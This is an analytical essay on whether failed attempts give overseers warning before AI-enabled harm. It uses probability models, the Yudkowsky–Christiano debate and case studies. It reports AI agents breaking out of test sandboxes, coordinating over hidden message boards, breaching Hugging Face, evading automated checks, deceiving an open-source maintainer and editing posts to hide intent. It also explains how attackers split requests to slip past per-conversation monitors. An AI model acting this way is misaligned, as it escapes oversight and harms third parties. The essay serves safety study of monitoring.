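If overseers notice 10% of failures, an actor who succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 34% chance of succeeding before they notice a failure. If the actor succeeds on 90% of attempts, that chance rises to 99%, and the chance of a warning before the first success falls from 66% to 1%.

Reliable first attempts remove fewer warnings where oversight was already poor. Overseers who notice only one failure in a hundred would miss the 5% actor 84% of the time anyway. The loss is largest for overseers who notice every failure, whose chance of a warning falls from 95% to 10%.

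The model assumes that the actor can keep trying forever. If the 5% actor gives up after five attempts, the chance of success before notice drops from 34% to 19%. The model also assumes that overseers act on everything they notice. If they act on only half of what they notice, the 5% actor's chance rises from 34% to 51%. Finally, it assumes that p stays the same, although a person who learns from mistakes will improve.

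Practising on a private copy of the target has much the same effect as reliability, because overseers never see the failures. Even an unreliable model may therefore give no warning if attackers can copy the target.

### If overseers can notice any action

The model's most important assumption is that a successful attempt leaves no trace until the harm occurs. But a successful run can contain many visible steps. The AI models that solved Zero Energy, for example, spent hours testing ideas inside the network.

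Suppose that every run takes 20 actions, whether it succeeds or fails, and that overseers notice each action with a probability of 5%. A run then passes unnoticed with probability 0.95^20, or 36%. Even an actor who never fails will succeed unnoticed only 36% of the time. If u is the chance that a whole run passes unnoticed, the chance of success before notice is

pu / (1 − (1 − p)u)

| Success rate per attempt | Success before notice if overseers notice 10% of failures | Success before notice if they notice 5% of all actions |
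|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 3% |
| 20% | 71% | 10% |
| 50% | 91% | 22% |
| 90% | 99% | 33% |
| 100% | 100% | 36% |

Reliability helps the actor in both columns, but in the second it can't raise the chance above 36%, because overseers notice 64% of all runs. This better detection explains part of the difference between the columns. If overseers noticed only 10% of runs, a perfectly reliable actor would go unnoticed 90% of the time, and watching actions instead of failures would help little. The strong form of the argument, in which nobody gets a warning before the harm, therefore requires that overseers almost never notice successful runs.

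More capable models' runs may be harder to notice because they take fewer actions. With ten actions instead of 20, a run passes unnoticed 60% of the time. Speed has a similar effect. GPT-6.2 Astra needed about 15 hours for Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra needed about 43. If defenders had a 50% chance of spotting an intruder within 43 hours, and were equally alert throughout, they would have only a 21% chance within 15 hours.

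The second model also treats the actions as independent, but a monitoring system may miss a whole type of attack. If half of all networks detect 10% of an attacker's actions and the other half detect none, the average detection rate is still 5%, but 56% of runs now pass unnoticed.

### The first critical try

An older and more extreme form of this worry is that an AI system will turn against people. Its best-known statement is *AGI Ruin*, published in 2022 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In it, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they operate a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. The "try" is the developers' attempt to build a safe system, not the system's attempt to do harm. But if such a system's first attack succeeds, the developers' try has failed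 and nobody is left to learn from the mistake.

Yudkowsky accepts that developers can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems beforehand, but he doubts that it will apply to stronger ones. Some problems may appear only at high levels of ability, and others may return after a patch seemed to fix them. One such problem is a system that behaves well to deceive the people testing it. If this deception is typical in how early it appears, he reasons, about half of the problems of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will first appear after the deception does.

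Researchers could try to produce the late problems early. Yudkowsky writes that to rely on this, they would have to foresee all the dangerous problems, reproduce them, and find solutions in the laboratory that still worked on the real system.

He does accept something like premise 1 for very large failures. When discussing whether an AI system could learn an enormous real-world task by trial and error, he notes that nobody gets "1000 failed tries" because people would notice.

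Paul Christiano, who had earlier led alignment work at OpenAI, replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He agrees that there will be a first critical try but disagrees that developers can learn nothing about alignment before it, and he thinks Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims. For example, researchers can already study small-scale models of alignment failures and work towards a better understanding of what happens inside AI systems.

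Christiano also doubts that a system could hide its abilities until it was ready to attack. He argues that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, which selects against systems that hold back. Before any system could overpower humanity, people would therefore have seen others do something slightly less impressive. He thinks researchers can also study deception in advance. Later problems would matter only if researchers solved deception, and they could then study those problems.

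He concedes that there is "not necessarily any 'fire alarm'" and that a catastrophe could well be an abrupt coup. People usually solve technical problems because failures force them to, but companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment. On this view, experiments can replace the knowledge people would have gained from failures in the world, but not the pressure to act on it.

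Yudkowsky returned to the subject in May 2026, in a post called *Irretrievability*. He doubts that researchers learn enough from experiments, and complained that critics keep responding as if he had said they learn nothing. One of his examples is Mars Observer, an $813 million spacecraft that NASA lost three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. NASA understood the physics and had experience from earlier probes. The most likely cause was that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, in conditions that tests on Earth could not fully reproduce. He thinks the step from today's AI to superintelligence is far larger than the step from a test chamber to space.

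People sometimes succeed at a complicated task the first time after practising in similar situations where mistakes do less harm, as with the Moon landing. This example does not show how well lessons from weaker AI systems will transfer to stronger ones.

Much of the disagreement is about the speed of progress. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* says Christiano expects small advances, each spreading through the economy before the next builds on it. Each system would then resemble the one before. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* applies this to recent models, arguing that the methods used to align GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4, because developers only need to manage the step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, then the next one.

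A commenter on that post objects that danger can rise suddenly even when ability rises steadily. A model slightly too weak to fool its testers looks harmless, while a slightly stronger one might fool them and escape. Performance on a single task can change that abruptly. In the Zero Energy results, one model failed every run and the next succeeded in all of them.

Christiano himself now thinks there may be little time left to learn. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him telling an audience in Toronto in November that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports an estimate by Christiano, who had recently joined the board.

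In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from the same month, Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. He expects fixing current failures, such as models that game their graders, to help for the next few model generations. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Christiano's recommendation as a pause in work on better algorithms until security and alignment are ready.

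These forecasts are one researcher's judgement, but they are consistent with his 2022 reply, because developers can learn a great deal about alignment from experiments and still not learn enough in a year.

### Whether a critical try has to happen

One way to make the idea precise is to define the first critical try as the first time AI systems could disempower humanity if they chose to. Until then, people are safe because the systems can't take over, but afterwards people are safe only if the systems don't try to.

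The definition doesn't imply that failure is likely. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, since the water could be poisoned, but has little reason to worry. Developers may not know when they are making a critical try, and surviving one would not protect them from a later one with a more powerful system.

How much warning overseers get would depend on how many AI systems a takeover required. If one system could do it alone, they might get no warning. Governments and companies could try to keep their defences strong enough that no single system could take over alone.

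If several systems had to cooperate, they would need ways to communicate, which overseers could monitor or block. Even so, this situation would be harder to avoid, because people will probably rely on some AI systems to guard against others.

A third possibility is that many systems seek power without coordinating. One might escape from a laboratory in one country, and another might escape elsewhere six months later. The first escape would be the kind of warning that premise 1 describes. If the escapes came only days apart, overseers would have much less time to respond. A visible first attempt might also encourage other systems to join in, so an event that warned people could also make their situation worse.

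### Whether clumsy systems would try first

A more hopeful argument is that flawed systems will attack, and fail, before capable ones are ready. An AI system that planned a takeover would have to guess when it was strong enough, because it couldn't fully test the plan without exposing itself. It also couldn't wait forever, because people might shut it down or a rival might move first. The system that most overestimated its chances would therefore tend to attack first.

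People in this debate have illustrated the point with simple simulations. In one, a thousand systems each need ten years to prepare an attack. Their estimates of that time average ten years, with a standard deviation of two. The lowest estimate is typically about three and a half years, so the first attack comes much too early. With ten systems, the lowest estimate is typically about seven years, and with three it is a little over eight.

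The calculation assumes that the systems make independent mistakes. A thousand copies of the same model would probably make nearly the same estimate, so the relevant number may be that of different models, which is much smaller. Rapid progress also weakens the argument. In another simulation, the preparation time fell from 100 years to one over 50 years, and capable newcomers attacked before the overconfident early systems did. When the preparation time started at 70 years instead, a premature attack came first.

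Overseers might also misread a laughably clumsy first attack as evidence that AI systems are no threat. A cautious system might not attempt anything until it was almost certain to win, and overseers would learn little from the failures of reckless systems about how close it was to that point.

Smaller crimes are a more promising source of warnings. Far more people want to rob a bank than to rule a country, and robbing a bank is easier. AI systems capable of robbing a bank will therefore probably appear sooner and be used for it more often. Such crimes would warn of greater dangers even if they succeeded at the first attempt. The original argument is therefore most worrying for dangers that have no smaller version, or whose smaller version appears only shortly before the larger one.

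### Moving the warning from the world to the test

Reliability also makes an ability easier to find in testing. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task 90% of the time, evaluators will probably see it succeed on their first run. If it succeeds 1% of the time, they have less than a 10% chance of seeing a success in ten runs, and need about 300 runs for a 95% chance.

The first model can include such a test. Evaluators run the dangerous task ten times before release, and the developer withholds the model if any run succeeds. Otherwise an actor gets the model, and overseers notice 10% of the actor's failures, as before. The last column gives the chance that the actor succeeds with no warning from either the test or the world:

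| Success rate per attempt | Test finds nothing | Success before notice, if released | No warning at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 9% | 8% |
| 5% | 60% | 34% | 21% |
| 20% | 11% | 71% | 8% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 91% | 0.1% |
| 90% | Almost never | 99% | Almost never |

The most dangerous ability in this model is one that works about 6% of the time. It fails often enough that it can go undetected in a ten-run test, but works often enough that an actor who keeps trying has a fair chance of succeeding before anyone notices. With only one test run, the most dangerous success rate is about 24%, and the chance of no warning rises to 58%. Larger attempt budgets therefore help most with abilities that work only occasionally. For highly reliable abilities, the warning comes from the test instead of from failed attempts in the real world, before anyone can use the AI to cause harm.

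### The right test, before deployment

That result assumes that evaluators test the task that later causes the harm. If their tests cover only half of the dangerous tasks, an ability with a 90% success rate causes harm without warning about 49% of the time, compared with 28% for one with a 5% success rate. In this model, the reliable ability is the safer of the two only if tests cover more than about three quarters of dangerous tasks.

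Nobody knows what share real tests cover, and the choice of test can matter a lot, as Kimi K3's contrasting results on ExploitBench and The Last Ones show.

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models the gap between what an AI system can do and what tests reveal. It places dangers on a single scale of severity and uses the most severe danger any test detects as the estimate of how dangerous the system is. This estimate is a lower bound because tests in the model never detect an ability the system lacks.

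Their tests have a sensitivity, which can differ along the scale. If it has a constant value r, the chance of detecting that a system has crossed a danger threshold is

1 − e^(−rx)

where x is how far the system has moved past the threshold. The chance is zero at the moment of crossing. With r = 1, it reaches 63% when the system is one unit past the threshold and 95% when it is three units past. Poor tests therefore underestimate the danger and detect the crossing late.

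In this model, overseers can gain time by setting a threshold below the level they fear or by making tests more sensitive. More attempts per task would increase sensitivity to abilities that work only occasionally. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting effort between tests near the estimated frontier of current abilities and tests for more severe dangers, which limits how late a detection can be. They also warn that competition between developers can discourage investment in testing or keep developers from acting on good results.

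A test before public release may still come too late, because developers use models internally first and a model's abilities can change between checkpoints, as Mythos Preview's did on UK AISI's ranges. Testing during development would catch more of these changes. For a model that anyone can download, the last useful time to test is before the developer publishes it.

The measurement argument is also weaker when the AI system itself is the danger, because a misaligned model might recognise a test and fail on purpose. A criminal who wants to misuse a model cannot affect how it behaves in a company's tests. Another commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that Anthropic's checks for misalignment depend substantially on its models not being skilled enough to hide it, and that this assumption is becoming less safe. Christiano's point about training is a partial answer, because a model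 that constantly held back would score badly in training. But a model could show its full ability on ordinary work and hide only its willingness to cause harm, so tests are probably better at showing what a model can do than what it will choose to do.

A warning from a test also reaches fewer people than news of a failed attack. Victims, police and journalists can learn of an attack whether or not the developer wants them to, while a test result reaches only the evaluators and the people they tell. A developer under commercial pressure may have an incentive to doubt the result.

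## Whether failed attempts have alerted anyone in practice

The argument about reliable first attempts assumes that overseers learn of dangers from failures. A failure can help prevent harm only if somebody sees it, understands it and acts in time. The simple probability models above dealt mostly with whether anyone notices. In practice, people have often noticed a failure within hours and then misread it or let the activity continue.

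### Aum Shinrikyo

On March 20, 1995, members of the doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring more than 6,000. *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the Japanese edition of a study for the Center for a New American Security, reconstructs the years before the attack from interviews with former members, some of them on death row. The group's biological weapons never worked. Its chemical programme succeeded after many failures and accidents, none of which made the leaders give up.

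In its earliest failed attacks, in 1990, Aum Shinrikyo drove trucks past two US naval bases, an airport, the parliament and other sites, spraying what its members believed was a deadly toxin. It harmed nobody, and the authorities never noticed, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. An attack that fails this completely may leave outsiders nothing to detect.

In the summer of 1993, the group tried to spread anthrax from the roof of its Tokyo headquarters, and this time the neighbours noticed the smell. Takahashi, Keim and colleagues (2004), in *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*, count 41 complaints on June 30 and another 118 the next day. Officials asked to inspect the building, but the members refused. Residents' demands then forced the group to stop and move out. Officials had collected some of the fluid that ran down the wall, but it stayed in a refrigerator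 for more than six years before anyone tested it for dangerous microbes. They had treated the incident as a nuisance, and once the smell was gone they had little reason to reopen it.

The clearest warning came from a successful attack on June 27, 1994, when Aum released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed seven people. Police suspected a local resident who kept chemicals at home. Two weeks later, a strong smell spread around an Aum compound in Yamanashi Prefecture and reportedly killed plants nearby. According to *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, Aum refused to let the police in and the police did not pursue the matter. In January 1995, an outside analyst named Kyle Olson called Matsumoto a dry run by terrorists and predicted that the next sarin attack would be in the Tokyo subway.

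The police eventually connected the group with sarin. *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* is a 2025 book by Kakimi Takashi, the most senior official overseeing the investigation. According to a review of the book under the same title, a police laboratory found sarin residue in soil from near the compound on November 16, 1994, four months before the subway attack. Police leaders worried that a raid would endanger their officers, and needed protective clothing from the military. They also wanted to use Tokyo's investigators, who had no jurisdiction until the group kidnapped a man in Tokyo in February 1995. They then set the raid for March 22. The group attacked two days earlier, apparently as a diversion, and may have learned of the plan from followers in the Tokyo police.

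According to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig and colleagues called the pursuit of Aum Shinrikyo "remarkably lax" but found that occasional police action led the group to shelve its weapons programmes several times. In autumn 1990, for example, police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that the group was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. The leaders assumed that a raid was coming and dismantled their facilities.

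The 1994 smell had a similar effect. The group destroyed the truck it had used in Matsumoto for fear that police would find it. The Senate staff report suggests that losing this truck, the only tested means of releasing sarin, may have influenced how the group attacked the subway. Poor equipment limited the number of deaths there.

Aum's incompetence produced years of signs, yet the authorities did not stop it. A more skilful group would have given the neighbours and police less to notice. Danzig and colleagues conclude that repeated failure by a determined group should not reassure anyone, because it may be a step towards success.

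### Nuclear tests

Overseers have much better instruments for detecting nuclear explosions. The 1996 treaty that bans nuclear tests set up a worldwide network of stations that monitors the ground, the oceans and the air. The network detected North Korea's first test in October 2006, even though the explosion was so small that many analysts considered it a partial failure. The United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions within a week. North Korea carried out five more tests over the next eleven years.

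In that case, many governments saw the failure, understood it and responded quickly, but not strongly enough to stop the programme. Unlike the Japanese police in 1993, they at least knew what they were facing.

A test can warn outsiders only if the builders think they need to run it. The United States used two bomb designs against Japan in August 1945. It had test-exploded the Nagasaki design in New Mexico the month before, but the builders were confident enough in the Hiroshima design to use it without a full test, so its first nuclear explosion was the attack itself. A worldwide monitoring network would have detected the New Mexico test, but that would have provided no direct evidence about the Hiroshima bomb.

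South Africa started preparing a nuclear test site in the 1970s. Soviet and American satellites spotted the site in 1977, before any test had taken place there, and diplomatic pressure led South Africa to abandon it. The weapons programme continued in secret. South Africa built six nuclear weapons without a confirmed test and revealed them only in 1993, after dismantling them.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

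In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations around the world. The company believed the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. It estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The hackers broke into a few of their targets.

Claude made many mistakes. It overstated its findings, claimed to have login details that did not work, and presented publicly available information as secret. The hackers had to check its results, which slowed them down. The targets might also have been able to see some of these errors, since failed logins can leave a record.

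Anthropic, however, says it detected the campaign because the activity was sustained. The company noticed the activity in mid-September and investigated for about ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. A model that made no mistakes might also have been caught, because it would still have had to work through a long list of targets. But it would have needed fewer requests, which might have delayed detection.

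The case supports the objection that overseers can notice actions as well as failures. It also shows that detection depends heavily on who runs the model. Anthropic could see the requests because the hackers were using its servers. If they had run a downloadable model on their own computers, only the targets could have noticed anything.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The technical report that OpenAI published on August 26 shows that some of its staff had noticed signs of trouble well before the outage in the timeline that CSIS cites. That outage came before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many agents were running at once, each on its own task.

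| Date in 2026 | What agents did | Who noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 8 | Tried to reach the internet during training and failed | Nobody at the time, as far as OpenAI reports | None reported |
| Around May 26 | Exchanged messages and reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team | None reported |
| June 27 | Scanned OpenAI's research network | A security tool, then on-call staff | Staff let the test continue |
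| July 4–5 | Overloaded a shared service until it failed | OpenAI's monitoring systems | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 |
| July 19 | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security tool | OpenAI stopped the test and identified its role in the breach the next day |

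The failed attempt on May 8 was the kind that should give a warning. OpenAI had accidentally given an agent without internet access a task that required files from the internet. The agent tried and failed to break through the restriction, but left a file on a shared service. Within days, other agents were using that service to leave each other notes. By May 26, agents had found a way onto the internet.

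The response to the June alert is harder to excuse. The staff who investigated it correctly concluded that agents in a hacking test were using the service as a message board and as a route through the network. They advised that the test did not need to stop, and the breach of Hugging Face began two weeks later. The alert may have looked unremarkable because hacking is expected in a hacking test.

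After the outage, OpenAI's security team took the problem more seriously and found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The team took the service offline and blocked the known flaws, which also wiped the message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of that response did not realize how significant the board was, although another team had seen agents using it in May. Agents rebuilt it on July 8, the day after testing resumed. Blocking the known flaws had not changed the models' tendency to look for new ones.

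Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its models' role through an alert about separate activity on its own network. While investigating that alert, OpenAI staff found stolen credentials and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced some of them after the breach.

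According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report shows that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and it calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

### What the test scores concealed

The agents were unreliable at their assigned tasks. The test, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks, and before the incident no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of them. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not solve a task as intended looked for the answer elsewhere, including on Hugging Face.

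The transcripts of these failed runs contained evidence of danger, often stated openly in the models' written reasoning. Failing at one task had led the agents to attempt something worse, and they succeeded. An overseer who saw only the scores would have found the failures reassuring.

Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. This complicates the advice to test models with large token budgets, because a longer run gives a stuck model more time to look for a way out of the test. Evaluators who raise the budget therefore need stronger containment and closer monitoring.

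Agents had repeatedly probed the systems around them in earlier runs, but OpenAI did not recognise the pattern until it later used automated tools to review millions of past runs. The probing had increased during one of the training runs that produced the model mainly responsible for the breach. Some agents had received rewards for it, which made later agents more likely to do the same. In one case, an agent gained full control of its machine to change the time on a social media post, which the tools it had been given did not allow.

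OpenAI already had some means of detecting the incident. When it tested the automatic reviewer it offers to customers on a set of runs from the incident, it found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI had not been using the reviewer when those runs took place. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an outside assessment by METR and Redwood Research found that the agents evaded automated checks at both companies but made less effort to avoid people. Someone reading the right transcripts in June might have understood what was happening.

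OpenAI responded much more strongly to the breach, changing its practice in a way it had not after the alerts in May and June. It stopped all work on the model mainly responsible and paused some of its other training for two weeks. It also turned the incident into a test, in which a model is given the hardest ExploitGym tasks and can try to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. Astra may behave better, or it may have held back because it recognised the test.

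### UK AISI's own incident

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, UK AISI found that models in one of its own hacking tests had attacked real people's projects. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

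In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created false identities to persuade the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When others challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a secure environment. The institute found no evidence of harm but acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on people being careful.

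These people saw the failed attempts, but they could not have known that the attacker was a model in a government test. UK AISI learned of the problem on July 28, when its own security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent had turned to Tor to get around restrictions imposed by GitHub, which hosted the project. This is broadly consistent with the argument about failures, since an obstacle forced the agent into more conspicuous behaviour. Without those restrictions, the agent might have continued unnoticed for longer.

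UK AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the unauthorised activity had been going on since July 25. The institute later worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify affected users. It had no system for monitoring this evaluation as it ran, and is now adding one.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). If each Mythos 5 run had carried the same independent risk, an evaluator who made only three runs would have had about an even chance of seeing nothing wrong. The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs, about nine runs each. Nine clean runs are consistent with a true rate of up to 28%, so they are weak evidence on whether any one of those models would have behaved better than Mythos 5.

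However, the runs were not really independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. As at OpenAI, an agent in one run could make misconduct easier in later runs.

It is less clear whether models had done anything similar in UK AISI's tests before July. The institute describes the behaviour as new, but without a thorough audit this can mean only that nobody had seen it before. It began auditing past evaluations for missed cases. It had allowed internet access in tests of earlier models because it considered the risk acceptable, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

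### Two alert systems, one intruder

UK AISI has also tested directly whether security tools notice an AI intruder. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, by the institute's engineers, describes a two-week exercise on a separate copy of its research platform. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One model found a five-step route that the engineers had not known about, using less than £150 of tokens.

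The copy had the same defences as the real platform. One basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to assume credentials (take on another account's permissions).

The repeated attempts are the best evidence in this exercise that failures give attackers away. An agent that chose the right credentials at once would not have produced that pattern, but it might still have triggered the traffic alert, which did not necessarily depend on a failure.

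The agent's reliability would have made no difference with the basic system, because an organisation relying on it would have received no warning anyway. If agents made fewer mistakes, organisations that currently catch intruders through their mistakes would need to rely more on other signs, such as unusual traffic. Detecting them this way may remain possible for some time, since Irregular found that evasion scores barely changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra.

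The exercise could not show what would have happened after an alert, because the engineers knew an AI agent was attacking and did not have to decide whether the warning was real. OpenAI's staff faced that decision in June and got it wrong. Detection rates from such exercises are therefore best read as upper limits on how often an organisation would stop a similar attack.

### Patterns across conversations

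A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse, but it may check each conversation separately. Attackers can exploit this by splitting a harmful project into parts that look innocent. The hackers in the 2025 campaign gave Claude small technical tasks and claimed to be doing legitimate security testing. Many of these requests would have been normal for a real security tester.

Failed attempts are also easier to miss when a monitoring system checks each conversation separately. Suppose the system flags any conversation with at least five suspicious requests. An attacker could make two in each of 50 conversations, 100 in total, without being flagged. A system that applied the same threshold to the whole account would flag the attacker in the third conversation.

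OpenAI says that its safeguards are now better at using context from several conversations, and that it monitors more of the activity of users it considers high-risk. It also sets stricter limits on what the model will help these users with. The added context lets OpenAI recognise a persistent attacker who would otherwise look like many unrelated users who each asked one odd question.

The same reasoning applies to a company's own tests. A single agent's note on a shared service might look like a harmless oddity, but hundreds of notes from agents that were supposed to be working alone clearly are not. When OpenAI finally cleaned up on July 20, it disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created.

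Linking conversations has drawbacks and limits. OpenAI warns that its monitoring can interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work and long-running tasks. An attacker can spread requests over several accounts or use models from several companies, none of which would see the whole project. Some recent models are also harder to monitor than earlier ones.

### The events missing from the record

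All these cases are known because somebody eventually noticed something, so they cannot show how often failures go unnoticed. Researchers know about Aum's failed releases of 1990, for example, because the group later carried out a conspicuous attack and its members then talked. If the group had given up in 1991, those failures might never have been discovered. Other groups may have tried, failed and dispersed without anyone finding out.

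Warnings that worked can also disappear from the record. If the police had followed up the smell in 1993 and arrested the leaders, Aum might be remembered as a strange sect that broke environmental rules. Long investigations mostly cover cases where the early warnings were not enough, so a collection of such cases will make overseers look worse at responding to failure than they are.

For spying and theft, by contrast, the record tends to omit competent attackers, because their victims often never learn that data was taken. Suppose clumsy attackers run 50 campaigns and reliable attackers run another 50, and victims discover 60% of the clumsy campaigns and 10% of the reliable ones. The record will then contain 30 clumsy campaigns and five reliable ones. A reader would conclude that 86% of attackers make revealing mistakes, when the true figure is 50%. Anthropic's disclosure of a campaign full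 of errors is therefore weak evidence that most AI-assisted campaigns contain them.

AI developers can correct for this better than police or historians can, because they can keep complete records of what their models did. When OpenAI reviewed past runs, it found misconduct that nobody had noticed at the time. But it searched for the kinds of behaviour that had already caused trouble, so it may have missed others. Reading a random sample of runs in full, including those in which nothing seemed to go wrong, would give a less biased estimate. If reviewers read 300 such runs and found no misconduct, they could say with 95% confidence that it occurred in fewer than about 1% of all runs. A company that carries out millions of runs could still have tens of thousands of cases.
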